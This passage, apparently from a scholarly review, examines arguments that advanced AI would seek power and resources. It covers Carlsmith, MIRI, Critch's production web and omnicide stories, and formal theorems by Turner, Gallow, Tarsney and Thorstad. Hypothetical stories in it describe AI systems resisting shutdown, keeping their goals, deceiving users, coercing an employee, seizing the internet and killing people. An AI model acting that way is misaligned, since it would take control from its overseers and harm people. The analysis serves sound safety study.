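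He takes more seriously the possibility that training works. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see, and this may teach an AI never to consider such plans, much as most people rarely consider murder. He thinks this would be difficult because the AI would be using an accurate model of the world to pursue a flawed objective, and would have to skip over power-seeking plans whenever the model showed they were useful. He calls this "a delicate dance", but doesn't claim to have shown that developers can't manage it.

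### From "resources" to "power"

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), published seven years before Carlsmith's report, based its argument on resources. It says there is no reason to expect artificial agents to have human motives such as "lust for power", since they wouldn't share our evolutionary history. It then says, citing Omohundro, that more resources would help with nearly all goals. By 2024 the usual name for the argument had changed. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, calls it the Problem of Power-Seeking.

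The newer argument still includes resource acquisition, but as one of several subgoals. Thorstad quotes the review's definition of instrumental convergence, in which the subgoals of acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown help with a wide variety of final goals. Some people have suggested that arguments for AI risk drifted over the years. Carlsmith sees some of this, but he thinks the basic idea stayed fairly constant: advanced agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were flawed, they might have reasons to disempower humans.

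The broader word "power" covers cases that "resources" covers badly. An AI that copies itself to another data centre, or talks a government out of regulating it, may gain a great deal without using any more energy or land. "Power" also suits AIs that are far from being able to rebuild the solar system, because political influence and money already matter. And an argument that ends in disempowerment doesn't need to show that everyone dies, which is the hardest part of an extinction argument.

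In the older argument, people would die because the AI would take the land that grows their food. The newer claim, that the AI gains power over humans, leaves open what it then does with them. The AI might take their farmland, or it might leave them well fed and ignore their votes. Under Carlsmith's sixth premise, either outcome is an existential catastrophe if the loss of power is permanent, but many readers would regard the two very differently.

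The phrase "power-seeking" may well lead new readers to picture a machine that enjoys being in charge, which is the human motive that the 2014 agenda set aside. Carlsmith says that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations, since power increases the range of things an agent can do. He mentions that an AI might come to value power for its own sake, for instance because gaining power went along with good performance in training, but he leaves this possibility out of his main argument.

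### Obstacles first, resources second

MIRI's position paper *The Problem*, published on its own site in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August, uses the language of both resource acquisition and hostility. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. *The Problem* supports this estimate by arguing that AI will far exceed human ability and persistently pursue the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethal.

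MIRI first describes people who get in the AI's way, and attempts to change its goals or shut it down, as obstacles. It then says that power, influence and resources would further most goals, and that this puts AI systems in direct conflict with humans "for resources and control". This part of the paper spends longer on threat removal, but the paper as a whole uses both threat removal and resource acquisition to explain the danger. In *The Stories We Govern By*, a comparison of three manifestos about AI, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) quote the MIRI paper's claim that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

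MIRI thinks that what looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another, so developers can't find and remove the part of the system that makes it dangerous. For example, an employee who finds a way around every obstacle is valuable as long as the company approves of the employee's goals. The argument doesn't assume that the AI hates people.

MIRI claims that nearly any goal would lead a superintelligence to harm humanity, because most states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. This is plausible across all possible goals, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, foods and gases, and few arrangements of matter provide them. But developers don't pick goals at random. MIRI responds that training produces unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal. It compares this to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants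 and produced animals that like sugar, a taste that served them well until people invented junk food. The comparison makes an imperfect result likely, but it is much harder to tell whether the imperfection would be large enough to prevent human survival.

In the LessWrong comments on MIRI's text, one critic objected instead that its argument relies on AI going very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The critic thought takeover would be about three times less likely if AIs about as good as people at software and research existed for three years first, because the stronger AIs would then arrive in a world that already had the weaker ones. A defender of the text compared AI to a dragon whose keepers must eventually be right about it when it is strong enough to burn the city, however slowly it grows and however much they learn from it as a baby. The critic didn't deny that handling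 a weak AI differs from handling a powerful one, but said that a difference alone doesn't make failure probable, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

This disagreement over the speed of AI progress affects the resource argument more than the participants said. An AI that wants the world's electricity could take it far more easily if no comparable AI existed. Slow progress wouldn't remove the AI's reason to want more electricity, but it would make taking it harder. After three years of near-human AIs, power station owners would have capable machines guarding their stations, and buying electricity might be cheaper than stealing it.

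AI companies have also linked acquiring resources with avoiding shutdown. MIRI quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as associating one of its higher danger levels with AI that is "capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" in the real world indefinitely. The passage describes an ability that would call for stronger precautions, but it doesn't explain why an AI would use that ability or predict that people would lose the resources they need to live.

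### Harm without a single plan

In all of these accounts, an AI has a goal and people are in its way. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, point out that most research on extinction from AI has concentrated on one misaligned system. Russell's earlier example of the coffee robot also involved one machine and one human. He and Critch now argue that focusing on a single system is too simple, and they illustrate what it leaves out with a story they call the production web.

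The story begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, then their companies. Firms that keep humans in charge can't match the prices of those that don't, so they automate or close. Quality of life improves at first because goods get cheaper and many people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Meanwhile, automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing find that they can trade faster with one another than with other companies. Eventually they supply all of each other's needs and no longer depend on other companies.

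Each firm pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals its software learned by imitating human business leaders. Nobody understands the firms' activities well enough to audit them. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the firms' facilities are well protected and supply people's basic needs. Arable land, drinking water and even oxygen begin to run short. At best, people shut the firms down and then live through decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. At worst, they go to war with the firms or die before they can organise a defence.

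This is a resource argument, and in some ways a better one than the paperclip story, because market share and profit are open-ended goals that real organisations already pursue. No engineer has to give a superintelligence a silly task. In the older argument, an AI takes resources from people who object, whereas in the production web people hand over control step by step because each step benefits them, and they can't take it back because they depend on what the machines produce. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

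The weak point is the assumption that people would fail to act for so long. In Critch and Russell's own historical example, the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted to wipe more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, but people then stepped in and reversed the damage. They reply, in effect, that reversal might not always be possible, and point to the difficulty governments have had regulating the oil industry. They give no figures for how much industry it would take to deplete the oxygen in the atmosphere, so that part of the story is hard to take literally. The depletion of farmland and fresh water is more believable, because existing industries already compete for both.

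Critch and Tsimerman summarise *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) as describing the risk that humanity slowly loses control of systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy or culture. People could lose their say in all three and still have enough to eat. Grey and Segerie call such risks systemic and stress that they can occur without any single AI system behaving badly. These risks include mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few hands, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines for thinking they used to do themselves.

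Critch had argued that researchers should focus on cases with many human stakeholders and many AI systems. Carlsmith replies in a footnote that he would feel substantially better if someone solved the simpler problem of getting one AI to do what one person intends. That might not be enough, because in the production web every firm's software could do roughly what its owners asked and the combined result could still be ruinous. But owners whose AIs reliably did what they intended could at least order them to stop, which the boards in the story can't.

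### Sorting by who is responsible, and by who intends to kill

Critch and Russell place the production web in the first of six types of risk, which they sort by accountability using a series of yes-or-no questions. If no unified group is responsible for the AI, the harm comes from diffuse responsibility. If a group is responsible, its AI may have a bigger effect than the group expected, or a worse one. The group may also foresee harm and carry on regardless, or it may want the harm, in which case the last question is whether the group is a state or a criminal. These questions cover every case, but Critch and Russell admit that this alone proves little, because sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

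Two of the six types involve resources. One is diffuse responsibility, which includes the production web. The other is "willful indifference", in which a company pursuing profit or influence knowingly allows side effects such as resource depletion, pollution and misinformation. The people who build and sell the AI are the indifferent ones here. An AI's own wish to avoid shutdown appears in a discussion of products that turn out worse than expected. The system might protect itself by deceiving its user or by creating problems that only it can solve, but the paper does not list killing the user as one of its methods.

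The later taxonomy by Critch and Tsimerman deals only with "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. One category covers cases where nobody intends to kill. In the other four, the intent comes from states, from institutions such as companies, from individuals, or from AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it fits. Critch and Tsimerman offer a story for each category as a possibility to prevent, not a forecast.

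In the story where the harm is unintentional, robots become common, people befriend them, and some countries grant them legal rights. By 2030, fleets of unionised robots work as legal persons and pledge their earnings to charity. Robots soon account for most of the world's production and consumption, and humans become a minority of both customers and voters. Farming then earns less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines, so food runs short. Most people starve or die of other side effects, such as pollution that doesn't harm machines.

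Even in this story, when a few people protest violently, the machines deliberately kill them "as pests". But most deaths result from humans losing a competition for land that the machines would have won without killing any protesters. The outcome depends heavily on the law. If robots could not vote or own anything, or if people kept enough farmland, the same economic pressure would have a different result.

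In the story of intent by AI, a program that runs social media imitates people and so picks up human-like desires to survive and thrive. It notices that humans might turn it off, or might die out and stop supplying it with electricity. It bribes and frightens an employee at another company into handing over a more general AI, and the two systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows and kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly for a time, because the economy still depends on them. When it no longer does, the AIs harvest living things, including the remaining humans, as fuel and building material for new carbon-based machines.

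In this story, the AIs make their first moves because they fear being shut down. They kill the last survivors for resources, since the survivors by then pose no threat and killing them gains the AIs only the material in their bodies. Critch and Tsimerman count this case as intentional, because the AIs mean to kill, and the farmland case as unintentional, though both involve resource acquisition. The division by intent therefore doesn't match the division between taking resources and removing threats, and a reader who looked for the resource argument only among unintentional cases would miss this story.

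In the other three stories, the intent comes from humans. Drones with rigid orders to retaliate turn a border dispute into a world war, a robotics company under attack releases a pathogen, and small groups that have rehearsed the end of the world in simulations carry it out. The taxonomy includes plenty of hatred, but mostly in humans. There is hostility in the ordinary sense among the small groups, where some members want justice for past evils and some enjoy having power over others.

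| Document | Stated cause of harm | Role of resources | Role of threat removal | Role of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | AIs with flawed objectives seek power until humanity has permanently lost it | One form of power among several | Large: AIs resist shutdown and may overpower people | None; he sets aside AIs that value power for its own sake |
| MIRI | A superintelligence persistently pursues a goal nobody intended | Large: AIs and humans compete for them | Large: people who interfere are obstacles | None |
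| Critch and Russell, production web | Automated firms compete and trade until they no longer need people | Central: land, water and oxygen run short | Small: war is one possible ending | None |
| Critch and Tsimerman, unintentional story | A machine economy outcompetes people | Central: machines take over farmland | Small: machines kill violent protesters | None needed |
| Critch and Tsimerman, story of intent by AI | AIs seize control and later exterminate the survivors | Central at the end: AIs harvest living things | Central at the start: the first AI fears shutdown | None stated, though the first AI has human-like desires |
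| Critch and Tsimerman, three stories of human intent | States, companies or individuals use AI to kill | In the background | None by an AI for its own ends | Present in some of the humans |

### Why a reading of these texts is not a count

Resources play some part in every account in which AI systems act for themselves, and they are central to three of the six rows. The rows are far from independent, since Critch is an author of four of them, so they don't show that about half of the field believes the resource argument. A story also shows only that its authors think something is possible. Neither taxonomy gives a probability for any of its types, and Critch and Tsimerman's five categories would be just as complete if one of them accounted for nearly all the danger.

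Conclusions about what a camp fears depend heavily on the texts chosen to represent it. Oldenburg and Papyshev picked one manifesto for each of three camps: MIRI's for people who worry about existential risk, one by the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want faster progress, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute for scholars concerned with present harms. From MIRI's text they concluded that the first camp expects AI to maximise control and acquire resources. They would have found an emphasis on power in Carlsmith's report and on competition between firms in *TASRA*. They say their analysis is a snapshot that doesn't cover every position.

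Other well-known documents pair loss of control with different dangers. Critch and Tsimerman describe the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, as considering both loss of control and biological and chemical attacks made with AI's help. They describe *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as leading to a decision near the end of 2027 after which humanity may or may not die out. Someone who takes either document seriously might be thinking mainly of bioterrorism or of a race between companies.

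The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the most widely endorsed of these documents, does not specify how AI would harm humanity. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. As MIRI quotes it, the statement is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories could have had different threats in mind, such as an AI taking over farmland, an AI that won't let anyone switch it off, or a war between states.

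## What the mathematical models prove about resources and power

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, but other researchers have tried to prove parts of it. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions about an agent and its world, but not that anyone will build such an agent. Readers can then ask whether real AI systems and the real world meet those assumptions.

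The older of the two best-known models deals with resources directly. The more influential one deals with options, and the paper presenting it offers only a conjecture that the result extends to resources.

### A world divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to give a mathematical basis for Omohundro's drives. Their model has one agent and a universe split into a finite number of regions, each in some state, such as "covered in wheat" or "covered in solar panels". At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there. Some actions produce new resources, which the agent can use in any region at the next step.

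The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi and whose computers are all in one region would be indifferent to the region next door, where people live.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", which is a plan for a region that may need resources to get started but gives them all back and yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later collect more than they cost. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model's three theorems, which in plain words are:

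1. If an agent is indifferent to a region, taking a cheap lunch there never lowers its total score, provided the plan doesn't tie up resources it needs elsewhere.
2. If the extra resources would raise its score elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from that region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, but could lose at most some amount *c* there, every best plan still takes resources from it whenever a cheap lunch would gain the agent more than *c* elsewhere.

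The third theorem covers an AI that cares about people to a limited degree. Suppose the pi machine gives intact farmland a score of 10 and ruined farmland a score of 0. It will build solar panels on the land if they would let it compute digits worth 12, a net gain of 2, but it will leave the land alone if the digits would be worth only 8.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also work through a toy universe made of bits. A 1 stands for unspent energy, a 0 for spent energy and an X for disorder. The agent can turn a 1 into an X to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose a 1 is worth three points in its favourite region and one point in the human region. Turning a human 1 into an X then loses the agent one point but gives it the energy to gain three. The agent will keep doing this until the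 human region has no 1s left or its favourite region has no 0s left.

If the human region has the larger weight, the agent moves resources into it instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't find this reassuring, because the agent still rearranges the region to suit its own preferences, and people's preferences about where they live are more complicated than wanting a large number of 1s.

Of all the models, this one comes closest to side-effect harm. It has no off switch and nobody tries to interfere, so the agent has no threats to remove, and it takes what people live on only because it can use those things elsewhere. But nobody interferes only because the model contains a single agent. People are part of the state of their region, like the wheat, and any resistance from them has to be represented as extra resources the plan uses. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each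 action will do, that having more resources never hinders it, and that regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics doesn't separate regions this way.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" says that its theorems aren't difficult, and that readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. The theorems make the argument's conditions explicit. An agent in the model trades with others only while trade gains it more than force would, and it strips a region to which it is indifferent only if it gets more resources than it uses. Anyone who thinks an indifferent superintelligence would leave humans alone therefore has to argue that taking our resources would use up at least as much as it gained. That is easy to argue for a weak AI facing armed states, and much harder for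 Bostrom's singleton.

Thorstad accepts that an indifferent agent would treat us badly, and compares its attitude to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning. But he objects that the argument for existential risk is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that care about people. The model does not determine the weight an agent places on the human region, and he expects designers to make it large.

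He also suggests two simple repairs. An agent could multiply the value of each plan by the probability that humans would judge it morally acceptable, or at least not catastrophic. This would rule out many bad plans, but the agent would still choose a plan with a 1% chance of passing if it were worth more than 100 times as much as the best harmless plan, and there might well be such a plan if the goal is open-ended. The agent could instead ignore any plan whose probability falls below a set threshold. This avoids the problem, but it requires a machine that predicts human judgement well and doesn't look for plans that merely seem acceptable.

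### Why more options usually win

Turner thought that both sides in LeCun's Facebook debate should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give that question one precise meaning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell had used for his coffee robot, in which a reward function specifies how much reward the agent gets in each state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

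A small example shows how the result works. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, which might be shutdown. The right path leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three other end states. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its goal, so we draw the values of the four end states independently from one distribution, for example by picking four random numbers between 0 and 1. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest value. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right and still one on the left, the probability would be 99%.

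The agent in this example has no fear of death. If shutdown happens to have the highest value, it goes left without hesitation.

The theorem counts rearrangements of values and doesn't depend on random draws. For example, the values 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them, and one of the states on the right gets it in the other 18. The same split holds for any four different values. When Turner and colleagues write that "most reward functions" favour an action, they mean that for any set of starting values, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. The theorem doesn't measure how often engineers would produce each arrangement.

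The general condition is that, once we relabel some of the states, the agent must be able to do everything after the better-supplied choice (going right) that it could have done after the other (going left). The paper's example has a shutdown state and two rooms, each with two places to go. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can't stay in one of the two places without leaving and coming back. So under most reward functions, the right-hand room is better than the left-hand one, and either room is better than shutdown.

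They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. The formula is:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can expect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is. A reward is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed, and the fraction at the front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

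The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. Numbers like these can arise when the action that leads to more power takes longer. For example, if a long road leads to all three available end states and a short road leads to only two, an agent that dislikes delay takes the long road only if the third end state is the best one, which happens a third of the time. Similarly, an AI that could finish its task with the computers it already has might have no reason to spend a year acquiring more.

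### From options to land and energy

The theorem is about keeping options open, not about energy, land or money. More resources often mean more options, so an agent that keeps its options open will often have reason to gather resources, but that link has to be built into the model. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around them.

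Their result applies much more directly to shutdown, because many models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. It therefore supports the motive behind threat removal better than it supports resource acquisition. But it gives only a reason to avoid being switched off, and doesn't show that attacking the engineers would be the best way to do that.

Using resources can also remove options. Someone who has built on a field can't easily go back to growing wheat there, so an agent that wanted only to keep its options open might leave the field as it was. The people who live off the field would be in danger if the agent fenced them out or later found a use for the land. The theorem covers how an agent gets into a good position, and what the agent does afterwards depends on its goal.

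Turner and colleagues say that they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. They also expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. The difference matters because an optimal policy perfectly solves a stated problem, and training usually produces a policy that does not.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the mathematics to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Thorstad classes their result with those about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, rather than with results about gaining power. Their extension therefore brings the mathematics closer to real systems, but it doesn't show that those systems would acquire resources such as farmland.

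Turner made a bolder suggestion in a 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli, which Thorstad quotes. In what they called speculation, they suggested that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, would at large scale produce agents that tend to seek power for most settings of the reward. They reasoned that a different reward would instil a different internal goal, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. "Most settings" again means most of the settings a designer could choose, whereas real designers try a few and discard those that visibly go wrong. That should help with visible failures, but not with an agent that behaves well until it can gain by behaving badly.

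### If an AI's desires were random

Gallow grants Bostrom a favourable assumption: without careful design, the desires of a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would be like a random draw from all possible desires. He thinks it fair to doubt this, since training an AI for a task might well make it want to do that task. But if the danger doesn't follow even from random desires, instrumental rationality alone can't produce it.

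Gallow first separates what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Some people have told him that the costs of getting such things would be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right about costs such as a dislike of effort, but a more capable agent would also fail less often, which makes an attempt more attractive for any goal the attempt would serve.

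Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. If Sia's only choice were whether to seize the world's power stations, we should think her equally likely to do it or not. With three or more actions to choose from, she is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the three actions have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This is because a gamble's value to Sia is an average over several outcomes, some of which she probably likes and some of which she doesn't, so a gamble is rarely her best option. A sure result is more often extremely good or extremely bad by her standards.

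When one decision leads to others, he finds that Sia tends to choose whatever allows more choices later, for much the same reason that the right-hand path was best with probability 3/4. He also finds that she tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them, after which she would certainly choose *a*. Keeping them leaves two possible endings, while changing them leaves one. If we draw the values of all three endings from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3.

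Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or resource acquisition. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives. Playing offers more possible choices later, so random desires are much more likely to make her play. An agent that likes having choices may therefore be reckless with its own life. Killing off humanity might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other thinking agents tend to force decisions on her. Gallow adds that a real tendency can still be tiny. For example, someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

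Gallow's results depend on the strong assumption that, when desires are random, knowing how much Sia likes one possible world tells us nothing about how much she likes any other. She could love a world with a billion paperclips and loathe one that is identical except for one more paperclip. Agents with recognisable goals have more regular preferences. Someone who wants paperclips generally prefers more of them, and steel nearly always helps. Gallow's random draw removes these regularities, which make resources useful for so many purposes. So he has shown that randomness by itself doesn't lead to resource acquisition. An AI with a simple open-ended goal could still behave just as Omohundro expected, but we would need a reason to think that training produces such goals.

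### An agent that could have almost anything

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He also considers an agent with a randomly generated goal, but he assumes less about how the goal arises. He assumes that no outcome gets special treatment in advance, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of a well-known argument that any sufficiently optimised agent would have to.

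Tarsney measures power by what an agent can make happen, and with what probability. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. Without extra money, an agent can raise the chance of any one of them to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. With the money, it can raise that chance to 80%, leaving the others at 10% each. Whatever the agent wants, the money improves its prospects. In cases like this, where an agent's abilities grow in every direction, he proves that an agent with a random goal will choose the stronger position with probability 1.

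An agent that cares only about A would also take risks to get the money. Without the money, it expects a 60% chance of success. If trying to get the money carries a probability *p* of ending with no chance of A, its chance of success is (1 − *p*) × 80%, which is better than 60% as long as *p* is below 25%.

This is the nearest thing to a proof that agents will want resources whatever their goals. Tarsney mentions money, energy and compute as examples of what could improve an agent's abilities in this way. He warns that applying the result to real situations involves "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices nearly always require giving something up, and the proof doesn't cover those choices. He proves some weaker results for less perfect cases, but also shows that no complete ranking of positions by power could work for every kind of random goal.

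His proof of this last claim compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth does better with the first ability, because it can rule out the one it dreads. An agent that wants just one outcome does better with the second, because 1/2 is more than 1/3. Neither ability gives more power overall, so we can't predict which one an unknown agent would choose.

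The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power would be the best possible position for an expected utility maximiser, and coming close would be nearly as good. Such an agent would have reason to seek power unless it already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would set back its goals too much. In a world more like ours, where even the most powerful agents can't get close to absolute power and seeking power is very risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

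This agrees with Bostrom, whose firmest claims about resources concern a singleton. It also means that the mathematics is most useful for reasoning about a machine that is already close to taking over, and is no help in judging whether any machine will get that close.

In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can gain power without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can gain control of the result only if others lose some. People who need farmland for food would be in this position if a machine were trying to use the same land for solar panels.

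### Would it rob the bank?

Thorstad's 2026 paper distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it. The third, which the argument for existential risk depends on, is that they would be likely to pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks neither the theorem of Turner and colleagues nor the usual informal arguments establish the third claim.

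One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem can be shown with the fork. Replacing the single shutdown state on the left with nine harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep, gives nine end states on the left and three on the right. Going left is then best with probability 9/12, which is 3/4 again. Thorstad calls the harmless network Dreamland. If agents really would tend to enter it, engineers could easily make them safe by adding such a network. But if a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states alike because they are so similar, then counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

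This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the count as a forecast. A defender could say that a real Dreamland would have to run on a computer, and there are far more ways to arrange the rest of the world than to arrange one computer. That may be true, but it matters only if the AI's goals depend on how the rest of the world is arranged.

He makes a similar point with someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. A decent person values these acts at, say, 1, −100, −150 and −500. The method counts the 24 ways of assigning these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime is the best choice. Nobody would conclude that the decent person will probably commit a crime, because the person's values weren't assigned at random.

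Thorstad uses bank robbery as his main example of how an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. He could use the money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He says that an argument from usefulness to catastrophe must show that AIs would care so little about such things that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

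This works as a point of logic, but it is weaker as a guide to what AIs will do. Thorstad's values stop him from robbing a bank, and people disagree about whether AIs will have such values. His reluctance would be good evidence about a machine only if it had something like his scruples, and strongly enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem covers the case where an agent has some concern for others but more to gain by overriding it. Most people also have limited uses for money, so the benefit of a robbery soon levels off for them. The benefit of more resources doesn't level off in the same way for an agent with an open-ended goal. And people with ordinary scruples have done much worse than rob banks when they acted through institutions. For example, colonial governments took land from the people who lived on it, even though many of the officials involved were no doubt kind to their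 neighbours.

Thorstad does have evidence that machines can recognise moral reasons. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot that he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked if it would consider infecting everyone, it answered that it would not, because its purpose was to save lives and end suffering.

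This counts against stories in which a brilliant machine takes an instruction absurdly literally. A system that can explain why the tumour plan is wrong hasn't misunderstood the request. But the exchange only shows what the model writes when asked about an obviously monstrous plan, and the model gives up nothing by answering. Thorstad points out elsewhere in the same paper that a system which wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so. In his 2024 paper, he had distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation and written that anyone who thinks superintelligent agents would lack the motivation must argue for it. That is fair, but his test is almost entirely about understanding, so it doesn't show that they would have the motivation either.

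Thorstad has a better point about the usual examples of training gone wrong. One agent learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut them all down as fast as it could in new surroundings. The second is a small example of an AI destroying a resource without intending harm. But both agents were very simple, and Thorstad argues that systems trained on a vast range of human text are much less likely to make such mistakes. He also notes that a misaligned AI isn't necessarily dangerous, for example if it only values green tea slightly too much.

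### The best reply

A defender of the resource argument does not need to claim that nearly all goals lead to disaster, because one system would be enough if it had an open-ended goal, limited concern for people and a good chance of near-absolute power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show why limited concern might not protect us, and Tarsney shows why so much power would tempt an agent with almost any goal. Thorstad himself calls this sort of misalignment "rapid swamping", in which an agent values something so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

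The defender can then appeal to Tarsney's reconstruction of the wider argument, in which a default tendency to seek power makes it hard to be very sure, before deploying a new agent, that training has removed that tendency. He writes that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". On this view, it doesn't much matter that Gallow finds only even odds, or that the theorems establish nothing about many situations.

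This is a better argument than the one Thorstad attacks, but it needs more premises. The even odds come from treating an AI's goals as a random draw, and people who train an AI to be helpful and then test it know more about its goals than that. The two sides disagree about how much more. Tarsney doesn't claim that actual AI systems will have anything close to random goals, and he thinks it's unclear whether making them safe will be hard. An AI would also have to acquire near-absolute power. If that took years of open competition with other capable systems, the people whose land and electricity it needed would have time to object.

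## Whether an indifferent AI would leave humans enough to live on

An indifferent AI would have less reason to take the world's farmland if it had to risk a war with humans to get it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that are indifferent to people and might be able to defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it. He argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in these AIs than in very powerful ones, because they would be less likely to win if they attacked, and would therefore also have less motive to attack and more to cooperate.

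Suppose the machine that computes digits of pi values victory over humanity at 100 and defeat at 0, and people offer it computing time that it values at 60. It will attack only if it puts its chance of winning above 60%. If it values the offer at only 1, any chance above 1% is enough. A machine with a goal that limited resources can satisfy might value a single data centre at 99, and it would then attack only if it put its chance of winning above 99%.

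Shulman suggests that if engineers can't make AI robustly safe, they could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. People could also make credible commitments that leave a dangerous AI with less to gain from fighting. Neither measure restrains an AI that is sure to win, unless what people offer is as good for it as winning. Whether people survive such an AI depends on what they have that it could use, and on whether it has any reason not to take it.

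### What people have that an AI could use

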